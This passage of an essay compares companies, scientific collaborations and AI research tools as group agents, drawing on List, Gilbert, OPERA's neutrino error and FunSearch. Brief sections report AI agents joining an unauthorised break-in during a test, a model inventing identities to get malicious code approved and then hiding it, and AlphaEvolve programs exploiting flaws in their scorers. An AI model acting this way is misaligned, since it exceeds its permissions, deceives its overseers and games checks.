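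Companies do worse on the other two. A firm can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. AISafety.info also suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, and a large enough group might include someone exceptional. But the group's success would then depend on finding that person and listening to them, which companies don't always do.

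### What companies do better than individuals

The most detailed comparison is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety. It goes through the abilities that might make an AI dangerous and considers which of them companies have.

Companies are clearly superhuman at work that people can divide up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because separate teams can work on the wings, the engines and the electronics. This is a cognitive achievement, and someone who denied that companies were ever more intelligent than people would have to explain why it isn't evidence of greater intelligence.

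Strategy is harder to divide. Arbital gives the example of a firm the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The firm could find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, but the rest of the staff would add little, and the firm would still lose to the world champion. In a real chess game played over the internet in 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

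The chess game is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tested only one way of combining people. Voting on each move separately makes it hard to follow a plan, for much the same reason that voting on each proposition separately can give a board inconsistent views. A company would be more likely to put one strong player in charge and give her a team of analysts. She would probably play somewhat better than she could alone, but the gain would be much smaller than what a firm gains by dividing up the design of an airliner.

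Hiring more people also doesn't speed up thinking that has to be done in sequence. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers in about a tenth of the time one person needs, because each can take part of the list. But they can't forecast next year's sales month by month any faster if each month's forecast depends on the one before. Many business decisions include some steps like this, and meetings add more time.

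Outsiders can often see that a company is making a mistake, which would be surprising if it were superintelligent. Arbital notes that a firm's share price often falls after it does something stupid, so investors evidently recognise the mistake. The economists who studied supermarket prices may have found another example, if they were right that the chains could earn more with local prices. By contrast, a person watching a chess program much stronger than any human can't reliably spot a better move.

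Arbital also argues that companies show little interest in improving how they think. Few use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. This criticism is rather harsh, since companies do train people, buy better software and reorganise themselves. But they cannot redesign their employees' brains, whereas an AI might be able to rewrite its own program, then use its improved abilities to rewrite it again.

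### Keeping the best of many ideas

A company can also collect suggestions from several of its staff and use the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has a simple model of how much this helps. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

With two people, the better idea is above the average of the two by half the gap between them. For independent ideas, the gap averages 2 × 20/√π, or about 22.6, so the better idea averages about 111. For n people, the expected best is

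100 + 20 × m(n),

where m(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n ideas lies on average. Its value is about 0.56 for 2 people, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The average best idea is therefore about 150 with 100 people and 165 with 1,000.

In the video, Miles gives lower figures of 107 for 2 people, about 125 for 100 and about 135 for 1,000. These would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, not the one he states. His main point holds either way, because each extra person adds less than the one before. With his stated standard deviation, the first 99 colleagues raise the average by 50 points and the next 900 by only 15. Miles leaves viewers to work out the figure for seven billion people, which is about 228 with the same standard deviation.

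As Miles says, even these figures overstate companies' abilities, because he assumes that people's ideas are independent and that somebody can recognise the best one. Colleagues have often read the same reports and learned the same methods, so their ideas tend to be good or bad together. Choosing the best idea can't remove a mistake that they all share, so if r is the correlation between the quality of any two people's ideas, the formula becomes 100 + 20 × √(1 − r) × m(n).

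An imperfect judge reduces the gain further. Suppose the company chooses the idea its managers rate highest, and their ratings have a correlation of r with the ideas' real quality. An idea rated two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be only 2r standard deviations above it in quality, so the formula for independent ideas is 100 + 20 × r × m(n). The table shows the results when each correlation is 0.5. In the last column, the managers' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the real differences between the ideas they are choosing from.

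| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Correlated ideas | Imperfect judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 | 123 |

With an imperfect judge, a thousand independent people do about as well as a dozen with a perfect judge. A company with 100 employees could gain as much by improving its managers' judgement from 0.5 to 0.65 as by hiring 900 more people. In the last column, a thousand people produce an average of 123, which one person working alone would beat about one time in eight.

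Some ideas may be too good for anyone in a company to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. Miles points out that if an employee had suggested that move to a company playing Go, its experts would almost certainly have rejected it.

The model fits strategy better than engineering. Boeing's engineers divide the work, test parts and correct one another's mistakes, rather than each designing a complete airliner so that the company can build the best one. The calculation leaves out this collaboration. Despite that limit, the model helps explain how a firm can be superhuman at building aircraft and still choose the wrong aircraft to build.

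### What the staff would refuse to do

A paperclip maximiser would turn its own designers into paperclips if that produced more paperclips. According to Arbital, a company would not do anything comparable, because it consists of people who would object. Even a tobacco company's staff do not want to die to increase sales. Directors and managers also have private interests that can restrain them. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to the shareholders.

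This restraint works best against plans that would harm the staff or expose them to punishment, and much less well when the harm falls on strangers, arrives slowly or is legal. The tobacco executives could keep selling cigarettes without sacrificing themselves, and for decades they had little to fear from the courts. Arbital's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a company would destroy humanity on purpose, but it doesn't give much reason to expect a company to behave well.

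Companies also have to deal with rivals, governments and customers who think as fast as they do. A superintelligent AI with a large enough lead might not need anybody's cooperation. Arbital therefore regards the slogan "corporations are superintelligences" as a way of assuming conclusions that need an argument. Someone might use it to claim that AI will be no more dangerous than companies, or that companies are the real danger, without comparing how companies and AI work.

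### Responsibility instead of intelligence

List compares companies with AI systems because both can be non-human agents that make decisions with serious consequences. He suggests that a group agent is a special kind of AI system, with people and procedures as its hardware instead of electronics. Unlike the superintelligence claim, this comparison doesn't depend on how clever either of them is, so a slow and rather stupid company could fit the description.

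List is mainly interested in responsibility gaps. A gap arises when an agent that we don't hold responsible does something harmful, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. One example is the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm, because the law did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent.

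It would be convenient to blame the company whenever its staff can't answer for the whole of a disaster. But a hurricane can also do damage for which nobody is responsible, and this does not make the hurricane responsible. The agent has to be fit for blame. List adapts three conditions from his work with Pettit:

- Moral agency: it can make judgements about what is right and wrong, and respond to them appropriately.
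- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

The manufacturer whose cutting machines lacked guards meets the first condition if, for example, a safety committee can decide that running an unguarded machine is wrong and the company acts on such decisions. It meets the third if it could have stopped the machines. Whether it meets the second is less clear if plant managers hid the accident reports from the board. Under List's wording, the company probably can't use this as an excuse, because the reports were in its own filing cabinets and the board could have asked for them.

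List proposes that regulators allow powerful group agents to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures ensure they are fit to be held responsible. These agents might also have to hold enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation. Under such a rule, the ferry company might have had to prove that somebody ashore would hear about safety problems and could keep a ship in port.

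List's second proposal applies a similar rule to autonomous AI systems, such as driverless cars and some medical and military systems. Either the system itself must be fit to be held responsible, or its legal representatives must take on responsibility for what it does. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator must pay for any harm the system causes, even if nobody was at fault.

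### The case against List's proposals

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List's paper accepted by the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that insisting on moral AI would mean giving up too much. A program might diagnose illnesses better than doctors do without being capable of any moral judgement. If regulators can monitor its performance and withdraw it when necessary, banning it for lacking that capacity would leave patients worse off.

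This is a strong objection to requiring moral agency, but List does not always require it. He would allow the program if somebody else accepted responsibility for it. The reply therefore also includes an objection to strict liability. The responsibility gap exists because nobody is fully to blame, so making the developer pay for everything assigns it more responsibility than it deserves. Some people in a company have at least agreed to answer for what it does, but nobody has quite that role for an AI system, which may change after its programmers have lost contact with it.

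The reply suggests that a no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without pretending that anyone was to blame. The scheme might not encourage developers to be careful, though, unless those with worse records paid higher premiums. The reply also says that the most plausible form of strict liability makes the company behind the AI pay, which is ordinary corporate responsibility and needs no new theory of AI. List could accept this. If holding companies responsible is enough to deal with most harm from AI, his first proposal matters more than his second.

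Another way to avoid the demand for moral AI is to separate moral agency from legal agency, as Fourie (2026) does in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, for example by signing a contract. It requires more than legal personhood, since a newborn baby is a legal person but can't sign a contract. Fourie classifies each kind of agency as individual or collective and as human or non-human, which gives eight combinations.

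| Example | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| An adult human being | Conventional | Conventional |
| A nation or people | Contested | Contested |
| A company | Conventional | Contested |
| An AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Fourie suggests that we may eventually want to give some AI systems legal agency without deciding whether they are moral agents, as the law already does for companies. Developers and owners would remain responsible alongside the system. Fourie admits that it would be hard to work out how to hold such a system to account. A court can fine a company because the company has money and its managers care about losing it, but it is not obvious what a program could lose.

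### Companies staffed by AI

The comparison so far has assumed that people do a company's work. Kuipers imagined in 2012 that a corporation, perhaps in finance, might one day have no human workers or even shareholders. If AI systems did most of a company's thinking, several of the differences between companies and superintelligences would shrink.

AI developers are the natural place to test the claim, because they use their own products. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September, Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second.

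The limit on speed would weaken first, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest. If AI did 80% of a project's work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, the project would still take a fifth as long as before. This is just an illustration, because a share of code isn't a share of working time, but it shows how much the remaining human steps matter. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

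A company could also run as many copies of a good AI worker as it could afford, but the copies' ideas may be too similar to provide good alternatives. If their ideas had a correlation of 0.9, the best idea from 1,000 copies would score about 120 on average in Miles's model, against 146 for 1,000 people whose ideas had a correlation of 0.5. The copies would match the people if their ideas averaged about 125 instead of 100. Somebody would still have to choose the best idea. A human manager might reject the equivalent of AlphaGo's move, and an AI manager might accept it for reasons that nobody else in the company could check.

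AI developers differ most from other firms in their capacity for self-improvement, because they can use their models to help design the next ones. A supermarket chain that uses AI still depends on somebody else to improve that AI. Anthropic's figures suggest that its models have begun to help in this way, but they don't show how much better the resulting models are than those people would have designed without AI.

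Losing staff who might object could be the most dangerous change. If a harmful plan needs the help of 100 employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only about 13%. If 100 copies of one AI system all made the same decision, the chance that nobody reports it would be 98%. Identical decisions could also help the company, since a developer that trained one copy to refuse would have trained them all.

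Real AI agents don't always act as one. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. We can't tell from these numbers whether the other 500 or so refused, were busy or never heard about it. Fourie describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several identities to get malicious code approved during a test, and disguised what it had done when challenged. A human employee might do this too, but would risk going to prison.

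These systems could cause trouble without outthinking everyone else. Rival companies and governments could also use AI, and the old restraints might still hold if each side's AI were about equally good. Those restraints would be less reliable if one company gained a long lead, or if regulators still needed months to investigate what a company's AI staff had done in an afternoon.

In July 2025, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox gave a talk at a meeting of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI on whether a group agent that includes both people and AI systems can be blameworthy. Pettit requires the members of a group agent to take part intentionally. If AI systems can't do that, a company with three directors and ten thousand AI workers is a group of three people, and the AI workers are equipment. If the directors left, the company might still be an agent, but it would no longer be a group agent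 in Pettit's sense.

A company with no staff or owners could still sign contracts, because the law already gives companies legal agency. An AI system might in practice acquire, through a company's charter, the powers that Fourie considers controversial when an AI system holds them directly. There would also be fewer people to hold responsible. List says that individuals share responsibility for what a group agent does only if they carried out the act, authorised it or designed the organisation. Only the company's founders and regulators might be left to answer for its actions, and they might not have known what it was about to do.

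## Judging a research team, a collaboration and a discipline

When scientists write "we found", the "we" may be three people in one laboratory or several thousand people in dozens of countries. They also say that physics has established something, although nobody speaks for physics. The main difference between these groups is whether anyone decides for the whole, as a board does for a company, so a small team, a large collaboration and a discipline need to be judged separately.

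### When shared agency is enough

Suppose four biologists want to know what a certain protein does. One grows the cells, one runs the microscope, one analyses the images and one got the grant. They plan the work together and correct each other's mistakes, much as the friends playing Haydn do. To predict what they will do next, we would look at the four individuals. If the analyst leaves, nothing about the team determines whether the others will replace her, choose an easier question or stop.

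The team may still have a view that its members don't share. On Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to speaking and acting as a single believer would. Andersen explains in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change* (2017) that no member has to believe it personally. The biologists might disagree about how the protein works and settle on a cautious sentence that satisfies none of them. If one of them then told a conference that the sentence was wrong, the others could fairly complain.

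The sentence is in a real sense the team's view, but the members' wish to publish together fully explains it. The view may not last long either. Andersen, in work with Hanne Andersen, argues that small groups can dissolve such commitments fairly easily, since a change of circumstances sometimes lets people break them without rebuke. Once the four biologists move on to other projects, probably nobody will mind what any of them says about the protein.

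Some small teams are better candidates for agency. A health study that follows the same volunteers for forty years may have a steering committee that appoints staff, renews the funding and decides who may use the blood samples. The study can then keep to its purpose once all its founders have retired. A laboratory where one professor decides everything can't keep to its purpose after that professor retires, however many people work there.

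### How ATLAS and CMS approve a paper

ATLAS and CMS are two large detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the collaborations that run them have the same names. Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *A continuous integration and web framework*, describe how ATLAS produces a paper:

1. A team proposes an analysis. The conveners who coordinate its working group oversee it, and an Editorial Board forms to review it.
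2. The team writes a draft. The Editorial Board decides whether the analysis is worth publishing in the proposed form.
3. The draft goes to the whole collaboration, and a paper approval meeting discusses the comments.
4. A new draft goes round a second time, and a closure meeting ends the editing.
5. The chair of the Publication Committee signs off the paper, and then the Spokesperson or a delegate does. The Spokesperson is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of ATLAS's results.
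6. The collaboration's Physics Office sends the paper to a journal. The team and the Editorial Board help to prepare a formal answer to each of the referees' questions.

A 2011 account by CMS describes a similar process. Members can look up every current analysis in a database and read each one at least a week before its authors present it for pre-approval. A review committee of about three people then takes charge of it. The authors announce their approval talk two weeks ahead and freeze the documentation so that others can study it. After the talk, the committee either approves the analysis or asks for more work. The collaboration also reviews the text of the paper, and the Publication Committee makes the final decision.

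Any member can therefore object to a paper, and objections can change it, but only a few people can stop it. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* describes how the authors rewrote their paper after comments from physicists outside the subject showed them that readers could misinterpret the results. CERN can also hold a paper back or ask for more refereeing, but it normally relies on a large collaboration's own review.

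CMS has separate rules for signing papers and for approving them. Members start signing a year after they join and stop a year after they leave. A newcomer may therefore comment on a paper she will not sign, and someone who left six months ago signs it. A signature shows that someone contributed to the experiment and could have objected, but not that they checked the result.

### Whether an approved result is a belief

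Suppose ATLAS publishes a measurement of how often a rare particle decay occurs. Most of the people who sign the paper work on magnets, software or other analyses and have no opinion about the figure, so "ATLAS found this" can't summarize what they think. In the case of the board and the machine guard, by contrast, the directors had opinions and the company's view went against them.

An eliminativist could answer that perhaps fifty people, the team and its reviewers, do have an opinion, and that the others trust them. This explains well where the figure came from, but explains less well what happens afterwards. Other teams in ATLAS may use the figure in their own analyses, and the collaboration may have to defend it to critics or publish a correction. All this could continue after the fifty had left. If it does, the figure guides the collaboration as a view in a board's minutes can guide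 a company, so we have good reason to call it a belief of the collaboration.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina reached a similar view by observing physicists at CERN and molecular biologists in their laboratories from the late 1980s. *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares the two groups. The biologists mostly had their own experiments, and their names stayed attached to the results. At CERN, nobody could have done the experiment alone, and the long alphabetical author lists did not show who had done what. She concluded that the experiment had in effect replaced the individual as the one who knows.

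The philosopher Ronald Giere objected that this goes too far. He accepted that the physicists and their instruments form a system that produces knowledge, but thought only the people in it know anything. If knowing requires a conscious mind, one could reply that he asks too much of a group, because List's definition of an agent requires only representations that guide action. But Knorr Cetina's observations of how physicists share work don't establish agency by themselves. The approval procedure is better evidence, because it settles which competing claims the collaboration will act on.

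### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

The OPERA collaboration had about 160 members and a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. It timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 km from CERN to the detector. On 23 September 2011, it announced that they had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by 25 parts in a million.

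The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic error, which covers possible faults in the equipment and method, was 7.4. Combined, they give √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six times its uncertainty. If OPERA had thought of every important fault, the result would almost certainly not have been a fluke.

Some members doubted this. According to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), discussions in early September became so heated that the collaboration took a vote. The spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, proposed releasing the paper online and presenting it in seminars before sending it to a journal, and a majority agreed. Individuals could then decide whether to sign, and about ten senior members of the 170-person collaboration did not. One of them, Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group, wanted further checks that nobody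 outside the collaboration could do.

OPERA then repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN and again found that the neutrinos were about 60 nanoseconds early. Reich reported in *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* that most of those who had refused to sign had now joined, including Hagner, who said, "We gained much more confidence." Ereditato told The New York Times that all of them had signed.

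In December, the physicists re-measured an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time to the detector's master clock. The signal took about 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006, because somebody had not connected a cable properly. This made the neutrinos seem early. The master clock also ran slightly fast, which partly offset the error. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) revised *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* to allow for both faults and found the neutrinos only 6.5 nanoseconds early, less than the statistical error alone. The revised author list includes Hagner and Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group and had also declined to sign.

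OPERA's two leaders resigned about five weeks after the collaboration disclosed the two possible faults in February 2012. Reich, in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports that a board of representatives from the member institutions passed motions of no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, at the end of March. Commissariat, in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*, gives the vote against Ereditato as 55%, short of the 67% needed to remove him.

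### What OPERA believed, and how it was corrected

OPERA could clearly take a position that some of its members opposed. But the September vote was on whether to release a measurement, and the paper contained no theory of why neutrinos might travel faster than light. Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group and did sign, told Physics World that some researchers would feel more at ease with independent checks, since the result "would kill modern physics as we know it". So it is safer to say that OPERA believed it had measured an early arrival and found no fault than that it believed in faster-than-light neutrinos.

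Letting people withhold their names also makes it harder to say who held the belief. A director who loses a vote is still part of the company that made the decision, but if a signature on the OPERA paper meant personal endorsement, the September claim may have belonged only to the people who signed. Gilbert's account has the same difficulty. Hagner publicly criticised the plan to submit the paper to a journal, and whether that broke a joint commitment depends on whether accepting the vote made her a party to one.

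OPERA corrected its result fairly well. Its own physicists found the faults and published them within about six months of the announcement. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, helped by finding no neutrinos exceeding the speed of light, according to a CERN statement quoted in Scientific American's *Faster-than-light neutrinos expose the inner workings of science*. The repeat run in the autumn removed doubts about the pulses from CERN, but it was less useful than it seemed because the signals went through the same badly connected fibre, so the two results shared an error.

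The vote was as much about how the spokesperson had represented the group as about physics. Stanco said many members thought Ereditato had not made it clear enough that the results were preliminary. A collaboration that disciplines its spokesperson for overstating its results has a better claim to conversability than one that lets its spokesperson say anything. The rules did not force him out, but he evidently found it hard to speak for a group in which most of the votes had gone against him. OPERA's critics got the resignations without winning enough votes, whereas OpenAI's directors had enough votes but failed to keep the chief executive out.

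The collaboration also outlasted the dispute. It was set up to detect neutrinos of one type turning into another, and it claimed that discovery in 2015 under different leaders. Ereditato and Autiero were still listed as authors on a later neutrino velocity paper (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012), so they kept authorship after losing office. OPERA kept its aim while changing its mind and replacing its leaders, which is good evidence of agency, though its members' own interest in neutrinos would also explain much of this.

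### Can a whole discipline believe something?

Neuroscience has journals, conferences and prizes, but nobody can approve a claim on behalf of the whole field. Its journals publish papers that contradict one another, and no spokesperson for the field has to explain the contradictions.

Gilbert nevertheless thinks that scientific communities have beliefs of their own. *Science as collective knowledge* (2013) explains that a scientist who is party to such a belief must not deny it "without qualification", and that colleagues may rebuke her if she does. Such commitments would slow scientific change and give an advantage to outsiders, who have made fewer of them.

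Andersen explains the outsiders' advantage more simply, saying that people with a different education see problems differently. In a comment on an earlier paper by Andersen, Gilbert argued that collective beliefs form easily. If one person says "What a lovely day!" and another agrees, they have formed a collective belief, and scientists talk to each other all the time. Andersen accepts this for a conversation or a research team but not for a whole community, whose members mostly never meet. She asks why a community would commit itself to a claim that nearly everyone in it already believes. She adds that if norms are joint commitments too, as Gilbert holds, then scientists may also have committed themselves to sharing counterevidence. A scientist who finds some would then have to break one commitment or the other, and it isn't obvious that she would keep quiet.

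K. Brad Wray argues that research teams can have beliefs beyond those of their members but scientific communities can't. Using a distinction from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, he says that the members of a team depend on one another's work to reach a common goal, like the organs of a body, whereas a community holds together because its members think alike. Consensus conferences are a possible counterexample. In 1994, the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel of fourteen experts how doctors should diagnose and treat ulcers. The panel listened to 22 researchers and an open discussion, then wrote a statement. Andersen finds it plausible that the whole research community tacitly let the statement stand as its view. In Wray's defence, she points out that such conferences are rare and most disciplines have none. The ulcer case also supports the idea behind his view, since the community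 seems to have had a belief only when it had a panel to settle one.

Alexander Bird thinks science as a whole can know things that no scientist knows. He imagines a Dr N. who publishes a discovery in a journal and dies. The few people who read the paper die too or forget it. Years later, Professor O. finds the paper in an index and uses it. Bird argues the discovery was part of scientific knowledge all along, since it was in the literature for anyone who needed it. Unlike Wray, he thinks the division of labour between specialists ties science together much as it does a team.

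Jennifer Lackey objects that acting on what one knows is a large part of knowing it, and a group can't act on something that none of its members is aware of. Bird could reply that people also know things they aren't thinking about, such as an old address that comes back to them when they see the street. But the person who remembers the address uses her memory for her own purposes, whereas Professor O. looked up the paper for Professor O.'s purposes, not for science's. Even if Bird is right about knowledge, science could be more like a library than an agent, since a library can contain the answer to a question without having any purposes of its own.

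### Getting results without a plan

Knowledge can accumulate without a decision procedure if individuals follow rules that suit their situation. Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, calls List and Pettit's theory constructivist, in part because it treats inconsistent majorities as a primary threat to a group's rationality and generally favours the premise-based procedure. He contrasts it with an ecological approach inspired by the economists Friedrich Hayek and Vernon Smith and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Hayek argued that prices let people use knowledge that no planner could collect. On the ecological approach, a group may do well even if nobody has made its views consistent.

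Disagreement can help a discipline. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a vaccine. Method A has a 60% chance of being the one that works and method B has a 40% chance. A laboratory that uses the right method has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody finds the vaccine is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 54%. If four try B instead, the chance rises to 68%.

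Nobody has to arrange this division of work. If all ten laboratories use A and each is equally likely to get the credit, each has about a 5% chance. A laboratory that switched to B would have an 8% chance, because it would have no competitors there. The philosopher Philip Kitcher used this kind of argument in 1990 to show that scientists who want credit may divide up their work better than scientists who only follow the evidence.

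A funding council could produce the same division on purpose, and the council might then be an agent, but the discipline would not become one. The council would see both methods and could move money from one to the other, while the discipline would still have only its laboratories' separate plans. Like a market, the discipline would respond to new circumstances only as far as its members' own aims led them to. Choosing consistent premises matters much more for ATLAS, which has to publish one figure under one name.

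### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 researchers, from an elite group of 12,935, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The median age at death was 61, and 185 of the deaths were sudden.

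Azoulay and colleagues identified each scientist's subfields with an algorithm that matches articles by their subject keywords and the words in their titles and abstracts. The algorithm doesn't use citations or collaborations, so it also finds people who studied the same questions but never worked with that scientist. For comparison, they used subfields of similar scientists who had not died. If outsiders' output rose from 100 to 120 articles a year in a dead scientist's subfield, and from 100 to 110 in the matched one, they would attribute ten of the extra articles to the death.

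After a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the star published more. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the outsiders' increase at 8.6% on average and described the collaborators' decrease as precipitous. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, not from among the star's existing rivals. They drew on different literature, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The findings may not apply to particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the research.

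Outsiders' output rose after the star died, so the obstacle seems to have depended largely on the star. Losing one person should have made little difference if the field had been resisting new ideas in an organised way. Gilbert's joint commitments don't easily explain the rise, since the death of one party doesn't release the others, though the star may have been the person most likely to rebuke a dissenter. Andersen's explanation fits the newcomers' unfamiliar reading better, but it doesn't explain why they waited until the star had died.

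The star may not have been resisting either. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used their influence over money or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. Most of the new work appeared in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. A star could have this effect even while wishing for more competition.

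Some of the collaborators the star left behind do look like gatekeepers. Fewer outsiders entered a field when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. There is also suggestive evidence that fewer entered tight-knit fields and fields built around a narrow set of techniques. The collaborators may have been protecting their own careers, or may sincerely have thought the newcomers' work was poor. To show that the field itself was resisting, we would need evidence that reviewers with no stake in the star's ideas kept turning outsiders away because a lasting rule of the field required it.

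## Judging a system of non-agentic tools and human selectors

Unlike a whole discipline, a laboratory that uses AI tools usually has someone who decides what to test, because the tools propose far more than anyone could test. If the laboratory seems to pursue a goal, the goal might belong to one selector, to the selectors as a group, or to the people and tools together.

### How these systems propose and select

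FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses different programs for the two jobs. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe the process in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The user first writes a program that scores possible solutions to a problem. A language model then writes short programs that generate solutions, and the scorer tests them. FunSearch discards the programs that don't work and stores the rest in a database. It then gives the model two stored programs, usually high-scoring ones, and prompts it to write a better one.

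FunSearch doesn't train its model on the problem, so the model stays the same through a million attempts and only the database changes. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, which was larger than any such set previously known.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, works on whole files of code and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

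Both systems need a scorer that is easy to run and hard to game. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology and clinical medicine often lack one, so people have to do more of the selecting. For example, a scientist who uses Google's Co-Scientist states a research objective, and a group of AI agents proposes, criticises and refines hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the system helped to identify drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and that experiments outside the body then supported those candidates.

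Co-Scientist also ranks its own hypotheses. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it uses an Elo tournament, which rates hypotheses by their wins and losses against each other, as in chess. Language models judge these contests, so a high rating shows only that the models preferred a hypothesis. Scientists still have to decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that systems of this kind continue to work under human supervision.

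Some of these systems are better examples of non-agentic tools than others. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system at the bottom of its autonomy scale can act only as its user dictates. FunSearch's language model is close to this, since it writes a program when prompted and then stops. AlphaEvolve as a whole is further up, because it can search for days without step-by-step guidance, and Co-Scientist's makers describe its parts as agents. The laboratory discussed below has tools like FunSearch's model.

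### Where the goal comes from

The goal of a system like AlphaEvolve seems to depend on its users as well as its scorer. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians supplied a problem statement, a simple starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve could not modify. They often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they had seen some results, so they kept revising the problem and the scoring.

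They had to do so partly because programs can score well without solving the problem. Bäuerle and colleagues mention programs that get a high score by returning an unexpected type of data. Georgiev and colleagues also found programs that exploited gaps in the scoring, such as when the scorer checked a condition at a limited number of points and missed violations between them.

When a program got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, the mathematicians treated it as a failure and repaired the scorer. The scorer was therefore only their current attempt to state their goal, and they could compare that attempt with what they actually wanted. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, which is further evidence that the user contributes more than a request.

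### Two proposals for research without an agent

Some researchers want to keep AI as a tool even when it becomes much more capable. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through comprehensive AI services. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources. One might design molecules, another plan how to make them and a third check whether they are toxic. Some services would help develop better services, so AI could speed up AI development without any one system trying to improve itself.

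Drexler argued that a collection of services need not behave like one agent with one goal, even if some of the services are agents. He also thought people could prevent services from colluding, for instance by developing them separately and using them to check one another. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the safety of his proposal depends on preventing unwanted collective agents from emerging. They treat this as something to test, because limiting each service does not by itself limit what the services do together.

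In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Both parts would express uncertainty as probabilities instead of relying on a single theory. Its developers would train it to explain what it observes, not to imitate or please people, and would design it to have no lasting goals.

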